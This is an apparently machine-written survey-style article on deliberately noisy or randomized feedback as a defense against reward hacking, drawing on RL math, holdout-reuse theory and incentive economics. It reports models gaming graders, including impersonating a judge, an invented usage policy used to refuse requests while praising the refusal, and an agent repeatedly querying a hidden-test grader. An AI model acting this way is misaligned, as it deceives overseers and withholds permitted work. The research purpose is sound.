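# Deliberately imperfect feedback as a defense against reward hacking

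## How graders are exploited and what imperfect feedback could change

Deliberately imperfect feedback is a family of proposed defenses against reward hacking, in which an AI model in training finds responses that score well without doing the task well. In each proposal, the developer degrades or varies the training signal on purpose. Some proposals add random noise to the scores. Others grade on a random part of the criteria, combine graders that disagree, subtract points where a score looks unreliable, or check a random sample of responses with a more expensive method. The hope is that the model won't learn to exploit a flaw in the grader if doing so doesn't reliably raise its score. Whether this works depends on how training uses the scores.

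### Training on rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model, or *policy*, assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. It produces some responses, and a *grader* gives each one a numerical score, the reward. Training then updates the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, so the developer's intentions influence the model only through the rewards.

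Graders produce scores in different ways. A *reward model* learns from examples of which responses people prefer. A *judge* is a language model instructed to score responses. A *verifier* compares the response with a known answer or runs tests on it, and usually returns 0 or 1. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that all of these reduce a complicated human aim to something easier to compute, and that each misses something different. A reward model may learn to give higher scores to long or confident answers, and a judge has the blind spots of its underlying model. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

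Much of the work on this subject uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy produces a group of responses, 64 in DeepSeek's own run, and the grader scores them all. Each response $i$ then gets an *advantage*, which sets the direction and size of its update:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

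Here $r_i$ is the response's own reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in its group.

If a verifier passes two of eight responses, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing response has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. GRPO also limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities and penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model.

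The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the responses score alike. A variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but skips the division. This difference changes how a random grader affects training.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the grader's score without doing the intended task better, and often doing it worse. An *exploit* is a kind of response that the policy can produce and the grader wrongly rewards. To detect hacking, researchers need both the *proxy score* they use to train the policy and a more trusted *gold score* that they keep out of training.

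The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they trained policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

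$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

which peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their peaks came later and higher. A KL penalty acted much like stopping early: it did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance.

Gao and colleagues also consider a proxy equal to the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Optimization would partly select for lucky noise, but the gold score would keep rising with the proxy. If the gold score were also normally distributed, with the same variance as the noise, each extra point of proxy score would still bring half a point of gold score. Noise of this kind therefore cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the proxy failing on responses unlike those it was trained on. This is a *systematic error*, a mistake tied to some feature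 of the response that a policy may learn to produce. A *random error* may depend on whether the response is correct, but on nothing else about it.

Giving the grader more data is a slow remedy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. When data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires about $M^4$ comparisons instead of $M$.

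Current models show the same rise and fall. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, using rewards from a weaker, frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In this run they used the answer key only to measure accuracy. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Training on the answer key instead reached 77.3%. The policy had learned to write authoritatively, to declare problems flawed, and above all to insert commentary impersonating the judge. Impersonation appeared in about 90% of responses 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

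Their remedy was debate. The same model also plays a critic, which attacks the solution and gains whatever reward the solver loses. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and held, closing about 45% of the gap to training on the answer key. The critic needed a length limit because without one it learned to win by being verbose. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post about the project, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that in every setup the team tried, a single policy trained directly on a judge's rewards learned to hack the judge. They hypothesize that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless the developer adds something to prevent it. Debate and deliberately imperfect feedback are two candidates.

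### Why random error averages out

Training follows expected reward. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability of a response $y$ and $r(y)$ for its score. The basic update multiplies each sampled response's score by the change in weights that would make the response more probable, and on average it equals

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\,\right]$$

Adding noise $\varepsilon$ to every score makes the average update $g + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\,\nabla \log \pi(y)]$. If the noise averages zero for every response, the added term is zero and the average update is unchanged. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves this for REINFORCE, the simplest method of this type, and shows that the noise adds at most a variance term inversely proportional to the number of samples. It also proves that systematic error, a bias $b(y)$ that depends on the response,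 adds a term to the average update that no amount of sampling removes. This term pushes toward responses with high $b$, which include exploits.

Suppose a coin flip decides whether grader A or grader B scores a response. The expected score is the average of the two, and the actual score differs from that average by zero-mean noise. Training on a randomly chosen grader therefore amounts to training on the average grader, with more variance. The setup of Kenton and colleagues shows how little averaging does by itself, since the reward was already the mean of eight independent votes from the judge. Averaging those votes reduces random variation but doesn't remove any flaw they share.

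Random pass/fail mistakes do not average to zero, and they shrink the expected reward gap between correct and wrong responses. If a verifier accepts wrong responses at a rate $\rho^+$ (false positives) and rejects correct ones at a rate $\rho^-$ (false negatives), the gap falls from 1 to $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$ (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025, *Noise-corrected GRPO*). If both rates are 10%, the gap is 0.8. This makes the update weaker, but it still points the same way as long as the two rates add up to less than one.

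### Two graders and one exploit

Let an honest response score 0.7 under both graders, and let an exploit score 1 under A and 0 under B.

| | Honest response | Exploit, only A flawed | Exploit, A and B flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score under A | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Score under B | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Average, or a fair random draw | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lower of the two | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

Training favors the exploit when A is the only grader. If A or B is picked at random with equal probability, the exploit averages 0.5 and loses, but if B shares A's flaw, it still averages 1 and wins. Even when B lacks the flaw, the randomness is unnecessary for deterrence, because a fixed average of both scores would deter the exploit just as well and with less variance. The advantage of picking at random is that it avoids running both graders.

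The margin also depends on the reward for honest work. On a prompt so hard that honest attempts average 0.3 under both graders, the same exploit earns more, at 0.5. A mix of graders can therefore deter hacking on easy prompts but fail to on hard ones, where a policy has the most to gain from hacking.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the penalty on exploits. Suppose one draw picks the grader for a prompt's whole group, and the group is half honest responses and half exploits. The exploits score 0.3 higher than the honest responses under grader A and 0.7 lower under grader B. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps the same size, so the exploits get +1 under A and −1 under B, which average to zero. Subtracting the mean without dividing restores the penalty. Drawing a grader separately for each response also restores it, approximately and in large groups.

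Whether graders share flaws matters most, then, and there is direct evidence that they can. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on small judges and used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, every policy ended in severe reward hacking, and larger judges only delayed it. When the judges did reason, gold scores rose too, but one such policy achieved this by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding praise for its own refusal. This fooled both judges and GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where the policy beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

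The graders in that case were related. The small judge had been trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, and GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same developer. When Liu and colleagues left out the imitation step, the policies raised the small judge's score but not the gold judge's. The relationship between the graders seems to explain a good part of the result, though one set of experiments cannot settle how far unrelated judges would differ.

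### Four ways imperfect feedback could still help

Unpredictability alone does not discourage an exploit whose average reward is high. Imperfect feedback can still help if it lowers that average, combines scores by a rule other than averaging, slows the learning of narrow exploits within a finite training run, or limits what the policy can learn about its grader.

Grader B in the example lowers the exploit's average payoff. Grading on a random part of a *rubric* (a list of weighted criteria) can do the same, as can random audits with a penalty. For this to work, at least one of the checks must score the exploit below honest work. Pure noise doesn't help because it doesn't distinguish between the two.

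Some ways of combining scores penalize disagreement more than averaging does. Taking the lowest score cuts the exploit's reward from 0.5 to 0, and it tolerates more flawed graders. If three out of four share the flaw, the average is 0.75 and the exploit beats honest work, while the minimum is still 0. Subtracting a penalty that grows with the disagreement has a similar effect. Both methods are common ways of using an *ensemble*, a group of graders whose scores are combined into one reward. But they also penalize honest work that some graders wrongly reject. If two verifiers each wrongly reject 10% of correct responses, independently, taking the minimum rejects 19%. None of these methods helps against a flaw that all the graders share.

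Random flips in the grader's verdicts can slow the spread of an exploit, which could matter because real training runs end. In GRPO, the flips also inflate the standard deviation in the denominator, and by the formula of El Mansouri and colleagues this weakens the signal most when successes are rare. With 10% flips each way, a prompt on which half the responses would otherwise pass keeps 80% of its normal signal. Where one in ten would pass it keeps about 62%, and where one in a hundred would, about 26%. An exploit that the policy finds only occasionally will therefore spread more slowly. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the fake-refusal trick began to spread rapidly only after some 700 to 1,000 training steps, in runs of up to 1,200. Unfortunately, correct solutions to hard problems are also rare, and the noise slows learning them by as much, so the delay helps only if the policy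 learns the useful behavior first.

The first step in limiting what the policy can learn about the grader is to hide which grader has been drawn. If the prompt reveals this, the policy can use the exploit under A and answer honestly under B, for an average of 0.85, which is again higher than the score for honest work. Noise in the scores also limits what the policy can learn, though less than one might expect. A pass/fail score carries at most one bit of information, and flipping 10% of scores at random cuts that to about 0.53 bits, so the policy needs roughly twice as many scores to learn the same amount. Liu and colleagues graded more than a million responses in each run, and at that scale needing twice as many scores is a small obstacle. Noise gives much more protection when the policy receives few scores.

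## Adding noise to the scores of a reused test set

Noise provably prevents people from exploiting a score in one well-studied setting, the reuse of test data. Developers often set aside a *holdout set*, data they use to test a model but not to train it. The first test gives a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on new data. But developers usually reuse the same holdout set many times, changing the model in response to each score. After enough rounds, they have selected a model partly for how well it fits chance patterns in that sample.

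### How repeated testing fits the sample

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how a contestant could climb the leaderboard of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, without knowing anything about the task. The contestant predicts hidden labels, each 0 or 1, and sees the score of every submission. She submits many random guesses, and by luck about half of them score slightly above 50%. She keeps those and predicts each label by majority vote among them, which combines their small advantages over chance. With $k$ submissions and $n$ labels, the vote beats 50% by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. A thousand random submissions against 4,000 labels would give a vote that scores about 61%, though on new data it would still be right only half the time.

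The problem arises because the last submission depends on the earlier scores. If the contestant had fixed all thousand submissions in advance, a standard bound would put every score within 4 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability. Statisticians call a query *adaptive* if it depends on earlier answers, and very little adaptivity is enough to cause the problem. For exact answers, *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) gives an error bound of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ that is the same for two adaptive rounds as for any larger number.

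AI agents also fit test sets in this way. In one case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent running the model GLM-5.2 had to build classifiers. It wrote a script that called the hidden-test grader in a loop and kept the decision thresholds that scored best. The log contains 128 calls.

### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout that controls access to the holdout set. The analyst may study the training set freely. To check a model, she submits a function $\phi$ that gives every data point a value between 0 and 1. If $\phi$ is 1 where the model is right and 0 where it is wrong, its average is the model's accuracy. Thresholdout then works as follows:

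1. It computes the average of $\phi$ on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It checks whether the two averages differ by more than a threshold, such as 0.01, plus some random noise.
3. If they do not, it returns the training average.
4. If they do, it returns the holdout average plus random noise, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
5. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 0.04 and a model scores 63% on the training set. If its holdout accuracy is 61%, the analyst will usually receive 63% and learn only that the two numbers are close. If its holdout accuracy is 50%, she receives 50% with a little noise added, and the answer uses up one unit of budget.

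The idea comes from *differential privacy*, a standard for releasing statistics about a database without exposing the individuals in it. Under this standard, changing any single data point barely changes the probability of any answer. A model overfits by matching details of individual points, so an analyst who learns almost nothing about any single point cannot tailor a model to it. She can still learn averages, because the noise is small compared with an average over thousands of points.

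Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data. The training and holdout sets had 10,000 points each, and every point had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, picked the 500 with the strongest correlations on the training set, and combined them into a classifier. With ordinary access to the holdout set, this classifier scored over 63% on both sets, averaged over 100 runs. When the analyst could access the holdout set only through Thresholdout, the classifier essentially did not overfit to it. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier despite the noise.

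The proof is in a longer technical paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The analyst chooses a tolerance, and with high probability every answer falls within that tolerance of the true value for the whole population. The number of queries can be exponential in the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that overfit the training set stays below roughly the square of the holdout set's size. However, the constants are so large that for a tolerance of 0.05, 1,000 queries, a budget of 10 and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof requires about 70 million holdout points. The experiment used 10,000 holdout points, with settings that the proof does not cover.

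### The Ladder

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy for leaderboards, announces a new score only if a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. It rounds each new score to a multiple of the margin but adds no noise.

This works because the contestant receives little information. If the margin is 0.01, her score can improve at most about 100 times, and every other answer amounts to "no improvement". By Blum and Hardt's counting argument, the answers to a million submissions then fit into about 2,900 bits, whereas exact scores on 4,000 labels can carry 12 bits each. With so few bits, there are few possible sequences of answers, and therefore few models the contestant could end up submitting. A moderate sample is enough to score all of them accurately. The worst-case error grows only with the cube root of $\log(k)/n$, for $k$ submissions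 and $n$ labels. Multiplying the number of submissions by 100 hardly changes this error, but would make the error of exact scores ten times as large.

Blum and Hardt ran the random-guessing attack against Kaggle's method and a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, using 4,000 labels for the public leaderboard. Kaggle's method, which reported scores to five decimal places, soon gave badly inflated results. The Ladder's results stayed within the error expected from chance, even after they adapted the attack to it. They also recomputed the rankings of a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions, and the order hardly changed. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest contestants, but it doesn't show that they needed it, because little overfitting had occurred in that competition.

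The Ladder has a narrower aim than Thresholdout, since it gives an accurate score only for the best submission so far. It also assumes one account per contestant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test samples sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested an even stricter version on AI agents. Claude-based agents developed models for eight tasks, including image classification and reward modeling, and after each attempt learned only whether they had beaten their previous best. On all eight tasks, these agents matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw full scores. However, the agents with full scores did not overfit either, so the result again shows that restricting feedback does little harm more than it shows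 a benefit. Restricting scores does not prevent overfitting once an agent can read the data behind them. When the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score by any means, the agents overfit. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data.

### How many adaptive questions a sample can support

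Noise only postpones overfitting. Hardt and Ullman proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014) that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm with $n$ samples can accurately answer more than about $n^3$ adaptive questions. If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, the same sample is enough to answer exponentially many. Steinke and Ullman lowered the limit in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) to about $n^2$, which efficient algorithms can reach by adding noise to their answers. In both proofs, the analyst uses the answers to work out which data points are in the sample and then asks a question on which that sample is misleading.

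One objection was that the analyst in these proofs already knows the whole population and so has no reason to make queries. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2023) removed this advantage and still found that answering more than about $n^2$ queries is hard. Thresholdout can handle exponentially many queries because it answers most of them from the training set, and only the queries that overfit count against its budget. The exact number of samples needed for a given accuracy is still unknown, and *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) treats this as a central open question.

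*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether the noise must be truly random depends on the analyst's computing power. An analyst with unlimited power can defeat any deterministic algorithm within about $n \log n$ questions. She simulates the algorithm on every sample it might hold and picks questions whose answers each rule out a fixed fraction of the remaining possibilities. An analyst with realistic computing power cannot do this. Against her, the noise only has to be unpredictable, so a deterministic algorithm can generate it from the sample itself and again support about $n^2$ questions.

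*Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2023) proves that computing each answer on a small random part of the sample gives protection comparable to adding noise, provided each answer can take only a limited number of values.

### From test sets to training a policy

The difference between a model's score on a sample and its true quality has two parts:

$$\text{sample score} - \text{quality} = (\text{sample score} - \text{expected score}) + (\text{expected score} - \text{quality})$$

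Here the expected score is the average score the same grader would give on new data. Thresholdout keeps the first part small but doesn't affect the second, which is the error in the grading criterion.

Most reward hacking belongs to the second part. Suppose Thresholdout protected a holdout set of prompts scored by the judge that Kenton and colleagues used, and impersonating that judge worked equally well on every prompt. The training and holdout averages would agree, so Thresholdout would return the inflated training average without adding noise or using any of its budget. This answer would be correct by the theorem's standard, because new prompts would get the same inflated score.

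Exploits carry over to new data in practice. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies were trained on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The scores it gave them also rose sharply on the evaluation set, but scores from a reference panel of graders rose much less and then leveled off. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes research agents that found shortcuts in their datasets, such as giving the most frequent answer in a set of math problems. These shortcuts also scored well on the held-out data.

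The theory partly applies to reward models, because some of their errors come from the limited sample of human comparisons they learned from. Aouad and colleagues trace the $\sqrt{K}$ in their formula for the achievable gain to earlier work on selection bias in adaptive data analysis. But once a reward model is trained, its weights carry its sampling errors over to every new prompt, so the policy faces them as systematic errors. To prevent this, developers would have to add the noise while the reward model is learning from the comparisons, because adding it to the rewards afterwards is usually too late.

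The $n^2$ limit covers questions that ask for an average over the whole sample, whereas a training reward is the score of one response to one prompt. So although a sample of 1,000 would support about a million such questions, nearly as many as the responses graded in each run of Liu and colleagues, this does not mean that noise could protect that many rewards. Noise of 0.01, which would be substantial in an average over thousands of points, hides almost nothing about a single score. Much larger noise would hide the score, but would average out over the many responses that use the same exploit. Thresholdout avoids this problem by refusing to answer once its budget runs out. The equivalent in training is to stop the run early, which limits hacking with or without noise. Averaging also defeated defenses of image classifiers that randomly altered each input. As *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False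 Sense of Security* (2018) explains, attackers optimized for the average result over many random alterations.

Noise is more useful when a system uses the scores only once. In *best-of-n* selection, a model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and returns the one that a reward model scores highest, with no further training. As $n$ grows, this increasingly selects responses that the reward model overrates. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyzes a version that adds noise to the selection step, as in differential privacy. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$ and the noise has scale $c$, the average overrating of the selected response levels off at $s^2/c$ as $n$ grows. The noise also weakens the preference for high-scoring responses. When $c = s$, the reward model scores the selected response above an ordinary one at most 76% of the time, while plain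 best-of-n approaches 100%. Doubling the noise halves the overrating and lowers the 76% to 64%. Because the analysis assumes normally distributed errors, it leaves out rare exploits that the reward model overrates by a very large amount.

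## Paying people by a randomly chosen formula

Noise in test scores limits what people can learn. An older proposal for deterring gaming is to tell people every criterion they might be judged on, but not which ones will count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who recommended in 1830 that civil service examiners keep the content of their tests secret. Candidates could not predict which part of the syllabus would come up, so they would have to learn all of it equally well.

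### Unpredictable targets for hospitals

*Targets, inspections, and transparency* (Bevan and Hood, 2004) made a similar case about England's National Health Service. The government had begun giving NHS hospitals and other NHS organizations star ratings based on targets. For the first two years, managers knew the government's priorities but learned only about a week before publication how it had turned them into ratings. In the third year a new body published the list of targets earlier, and critics wanted the full formula before each year began.

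Bevan and Hood thought this would make gaming easier. They recall the (probably apocryphal) Soviet factory that made only enormous nails because planners had set its target in tonnes. If the manager had not known whether the planners would weigh the nails or count them, making only giant ones would have been risky. They proposed making the weights on hospital targets unpredictable in the same way.

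Bevan and Hood did not want everything to be random. Inspections announced in advance encourage organizations to examine themselves, and managers who face too much unpredictability may stop planning and treat their ratings as a lottery. They argue by analogy, and offer no data on whether hospitals gamed the ratings less in the first two years. A 2022 commentary on health inspections, *What Might Be Required for Inspections to Be Considered Fair?*, accepts that unchanging criteria invite gaming, but holds that, in fairness, organizations should still know beforehand what inspectors might judge them on.

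A secret exam affects students in two ways. First, when examiners draw the topics at random instead of announcing them, every topic earns some marks on average, so even a student who cares only about her average mark has a reason to study beyond a short list. The second effect depends on her attitude to risk. If she has learned half the syllabus, she may do brilliantly or fail, and if she fears failure enough, she will learn the rest. The first effect carries over easily to training an AI model because it works through the average reward. Ederer and colleagues model only the second effect.

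### Two tasks and a coin toss

A worker divides his effort between two tasks. He finds one of them cheaper, in the sense that it takes less out of him, and only he knows which. If he puts effort $e_c$ into the cheaper task and $e_d$ into the dearer one, his cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(e_c + \lambda e_d)^2, \qquad \lambda > 1$$

The employer observes the worker's performance on each task, which equals his effort plus a random measurement error. She wants both tasks done. Her benefit is a weighted average of the two efforts, in which the smaller effort has $\delta$ times the weight of the larger.

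Suppose she pays a fixed rate for each task. The worker weighs pay against effort, so he will do both tasks only if the one he finds harder pays exactly $\lambda$ times as much as the other. But she doesn't know which one that is. Offering a choice of two contracts, each paying more for a different task, doesn't solve the problem. The worker is meant to choose the contract that pays more for his harder task, but he does better by choosing the one that pays more for his easier task and doing only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of fixed-rate contracts gets both types of worker to do both tasks, however small the difference in effort between the tasks.

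The random scheme uses two formulas. One pays a rate $\beta$ for the first task and $k\beta$ for the second, where $k$ is below 1 and can be negative. The other swaps the rates. A coin toss decides which one applies, and the worker chooses his efforts without knowing the result. The two possible payments differ by $\beta(1-k)$ times the gap between his efforts. If he works equally on both tasks, he gets the same pay either way, apart from measurement error. Balancing his efforts therefore insures him against the coin toss, so a risk-averse worker is willing to do some of the task he finds harder.

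Ederer and colleagues measure risk aversion by a coefficient $r$, which is 0 for someone who cares only about average pay. When the worker does both tasks, his efforts satisfy

$$e_c + \lambda e_d = \frac{\beta(1+k)}{1+\lambda}, \qquad e_c - e_d = \frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)}\,\ln\frac{\lambda-k}{1-k\lambda}$$

The gap narrows if he is more risk-averse, if the stakes $\beta$ are higher, or if a lower $k$ makes the two formulas more different.

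For example, suppose a unit of effort costs 1.5 times as much on the costlier task ($\lambda = 1.5$), and the employer pays 10 per unit for whichever task is chosen by coin flip and nothing for the other ($\beta = 10$, $k = 0$). A unit of effort on either task then earns 5 on average.

| | Risk-neutral worker ($r = 0$) | Risk-averse worker ($r = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on the cheaper task | 5 | 1.84 |
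| Effort on the dearer task | 0 | 1.44 |
| Pay if the coin picks the cheaper task | 50 | 18.4 |
| Pay if the coin picks the dearer task | 0 | 14.4 |

The risk-neutral worker puts everything into the cheaper task, exactly as he would if the employer paid a fixed 5 per unit for both. After subtracting his cost of 12.5, he gains 12.5 on average. The risk-averse worker could do the same, but a coin toss between 50 and 0 is worth only about 6.9 to him, so he would end up 5.6 behind. The balanced plan gains him 8.4 on average, which is worth 8.2 to him after accounting for the small remaining risk. He would still do some of both tasks if he were somewhat less risk-averse, but he drops the more expensive one if $r$ falls below about 0.01.

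### When the random formula wins

The employer has to pay for the risk she creates, because a risk-averse worker will not take the job without compensation. Ederer and colleagues show that some fixed-rate contract beats the random scheme if any one of three conditions holds:

- The worker has no private information about which task is cheaper for him. The employer can then set the right rates directly.
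- He is not risk-averse enough for the random scheme to get him to do both tasks. She would be paying for risk that changes nothing.
- The employer cares too little about balance, with $\delta$ no greater than $\lambda$. It is then more efficient to let each worker specialize.

If the employer cares enough about balance, the random scheme beats every fixed-rate menu in three other situations. In the first, the two tasks take the worker almost the same effort, so he can easily insure himself and bears little risk. In the second, he is very risk-averse and the measurement errors are small, so he insures himself almost completely. In the third, the measurement errors are tiny or nearly identical across the two tasks. Employers normally benefit from rewarding both tasks at similar rates because independent errors partly cancel. Here that benefit is negligible, so the employer can make the two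 formulas as different as she needs to. In each of these limits, she does nearly as well as if she knew which task the worker found easier. Away from the limits, Ederer and colleagues relied on numerical calculations, which pointed the same way.

These comparisons cover only contracts in which pay rises linearly with measured performance. Ederer and colleagues note that if the employer could use any formula, she could replace the coin toss with a fixed nonlinear contract that creates the same incentives and costs her less. They exclude such contracts because people find them hard to understand, citing experiments by Abeler and Jäger (2015) in which people's choices were further from the most profitable one when pay schemes were complicated. This reason doesn't apply to AI training, where the reward formula is code that the policy doesn't have to understand. A developer who wants the effect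 of the random scheme can program the nonlinear formula directly.

### Randomness without risk aversion

Randomness can also deter gaming by people who are indifferent to risk, if gaming costs them something. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) considers an institution that accepts or rejects people by one feature, such as a test score. People can raise their score at a cost without becoming better qualified. They do so whenever the increase in their chance of acceptance is worth more than the cost.

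In one of their examples, half the population is unqualified and has a score of 1, and the other half is qualified and has a score of 2. Acceptance is worth 1, and raising a score from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. If the institution accepts only people with a 2, everyone with a 1 raises it to 2, so the institution accepts everybody and is right half the time. No other fixed rule does better. If the institution instead accepts everyone with a 2 and tosses a coin for each person with a 1, raising the score improves a person's chances by only 0.5. That is worth no more than it costs, so nobody does it. The institution then judges all the qualified people and half the unqualified correctly, so it is right 75% of the time.

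A fixed rule can sometimes match this by raising the pass mark. Suppose scores run from 1 to 100, people are qualified from 50 upward, and each extra point costs a third of what passing is worth. A pass mark of 52 then keeps out everyone below 50, but qualified people with 50 or 51 have to pay to reach it. Braverman and Garg subtract such spending from accuracy to measure a rule's efficiency. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, some rule achieves maximum efficiency while giving nobody a reason to game it, and that this rule is usually random. Raising the pass mark doesn't work when the highest possible score costs little to reach, as in the first example. The same problem arises when an exploit earns full marks from a grader.

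The institution also has to keep its promise to randomize. Once people stop gaming, their scores are honest, and the institution is tempted to apply the strict rule after all because that could make its decisions more accurate. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation exists for every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one. They suggest adding noise to the scores themselves, for instance by restricting what the institution may see, because this is easier to stick to. In some of their examples, such noise makes decisions more accurate overall and equally accurate for two groups that differ in how hard it is for them to game. Keeping promises is less of a problem in Ederer and colleagues' model, because the worker behaves the same way whether the employer commits to the odds beforehand or chooses them at the same time as he chooses his efforts.

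Developers can commit to randomizing by writing it into the training code. The cost of gaming is harder to reproduce, because a policy doesn't pay for using an exploit unless the developer charges for it. The KL penalty is such a charge, since it makes large departures from the reference model expensive. With a penalty of strength $\tau$, the policy that does best gives each response a probability proportional to

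$$\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(r(y)/\tau\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference model. Accepting half of all failing responses at random would halve the difference in expected reward between passing and failing, and by this formula that is equivalent to doubling $\tau$. The developer could simply raise the penalty, without the extra variance, though this holds back useful learning along with the exploits.

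### Restoring the insurance motive in training

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward, so it trains models to act like the risk-neutral worker, who neglects one task completely if that pays best on average. A model that reasons about how it will be graded might behave more cautiously, but the training objective gives it no incentive to.

A developer can supply the missing motive by changing the reward, for instance by making it a *concave* function of the score, such as the square root, so that each additional point is worth less than the one before. On the hard prompt discussed earlier, an honest response scores 0.3 under both graders, while an exploit scores 1 under grader A and 0 under grader B. If a coin toss picks the grader, the exploit averages 0.5 and the honest response 0.3. With square roots, the exploit still averages 0.5, but the honest response now earns more,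 about 0.55.

The square root has to apply to each grader's score before averaging. Taking the square root of the average would still give the exploit the higher reward, because its average is higher. The coin toss is again optional, since averaging the two square roots gives the same expected reward. Taking the lower score or subtracting a penalty for variance would also discourage uneven scores.

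Concave rewards don't deter an exploit that both graders accept, and they also penalize some honest work. A response that scores 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher average than one that scores 0.45 twice, but a lower average square root (0.63 against 0.67). If the graders disagree for good reasons, such as when one recognizes an unusual but correct approach, the policy learns to avoid such responses and write something that both graders find passable.

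The method also fails when each response receives only a pass or a fail. The square roots of 0 and 1 are 0 and 1, and any other function of a pass/fail score can only shift or stretch it. If the honest average of 0.3 means that three in ten attempts pass, the exploit keeps its lead of 0.5 to 0.3. Ederer and colleagues point out that a random pay formula would likewise give even a risk-averse worker no reason to balance his efforts in an earlier model by MacDonald and Marx, where each task either succeeds or fails. With pass/fail verifiers, the developer would have to require each response to pass both.

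GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the benefit of a concave reward, just as it can cancel the penalty on exploits. If one coin toss picks the grader for a whole group and the group contains only two different scores, the advantages are the same with or without the square root. To keep the benefit, the developer can skip the division, or average the square roots of the two graders' scores for each response before computing advantages.

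## Random errors in verifiers

The simplest way to deliberately degrade a pass/fail verifier is to reverse some of its verdicts at random, which requires no new criteria or second grader. Several groups have trained models this way, mostly to learn how much harm accidental errors do. Their results also show whether random errors can protect against exploits.

### How flips shrink the signal

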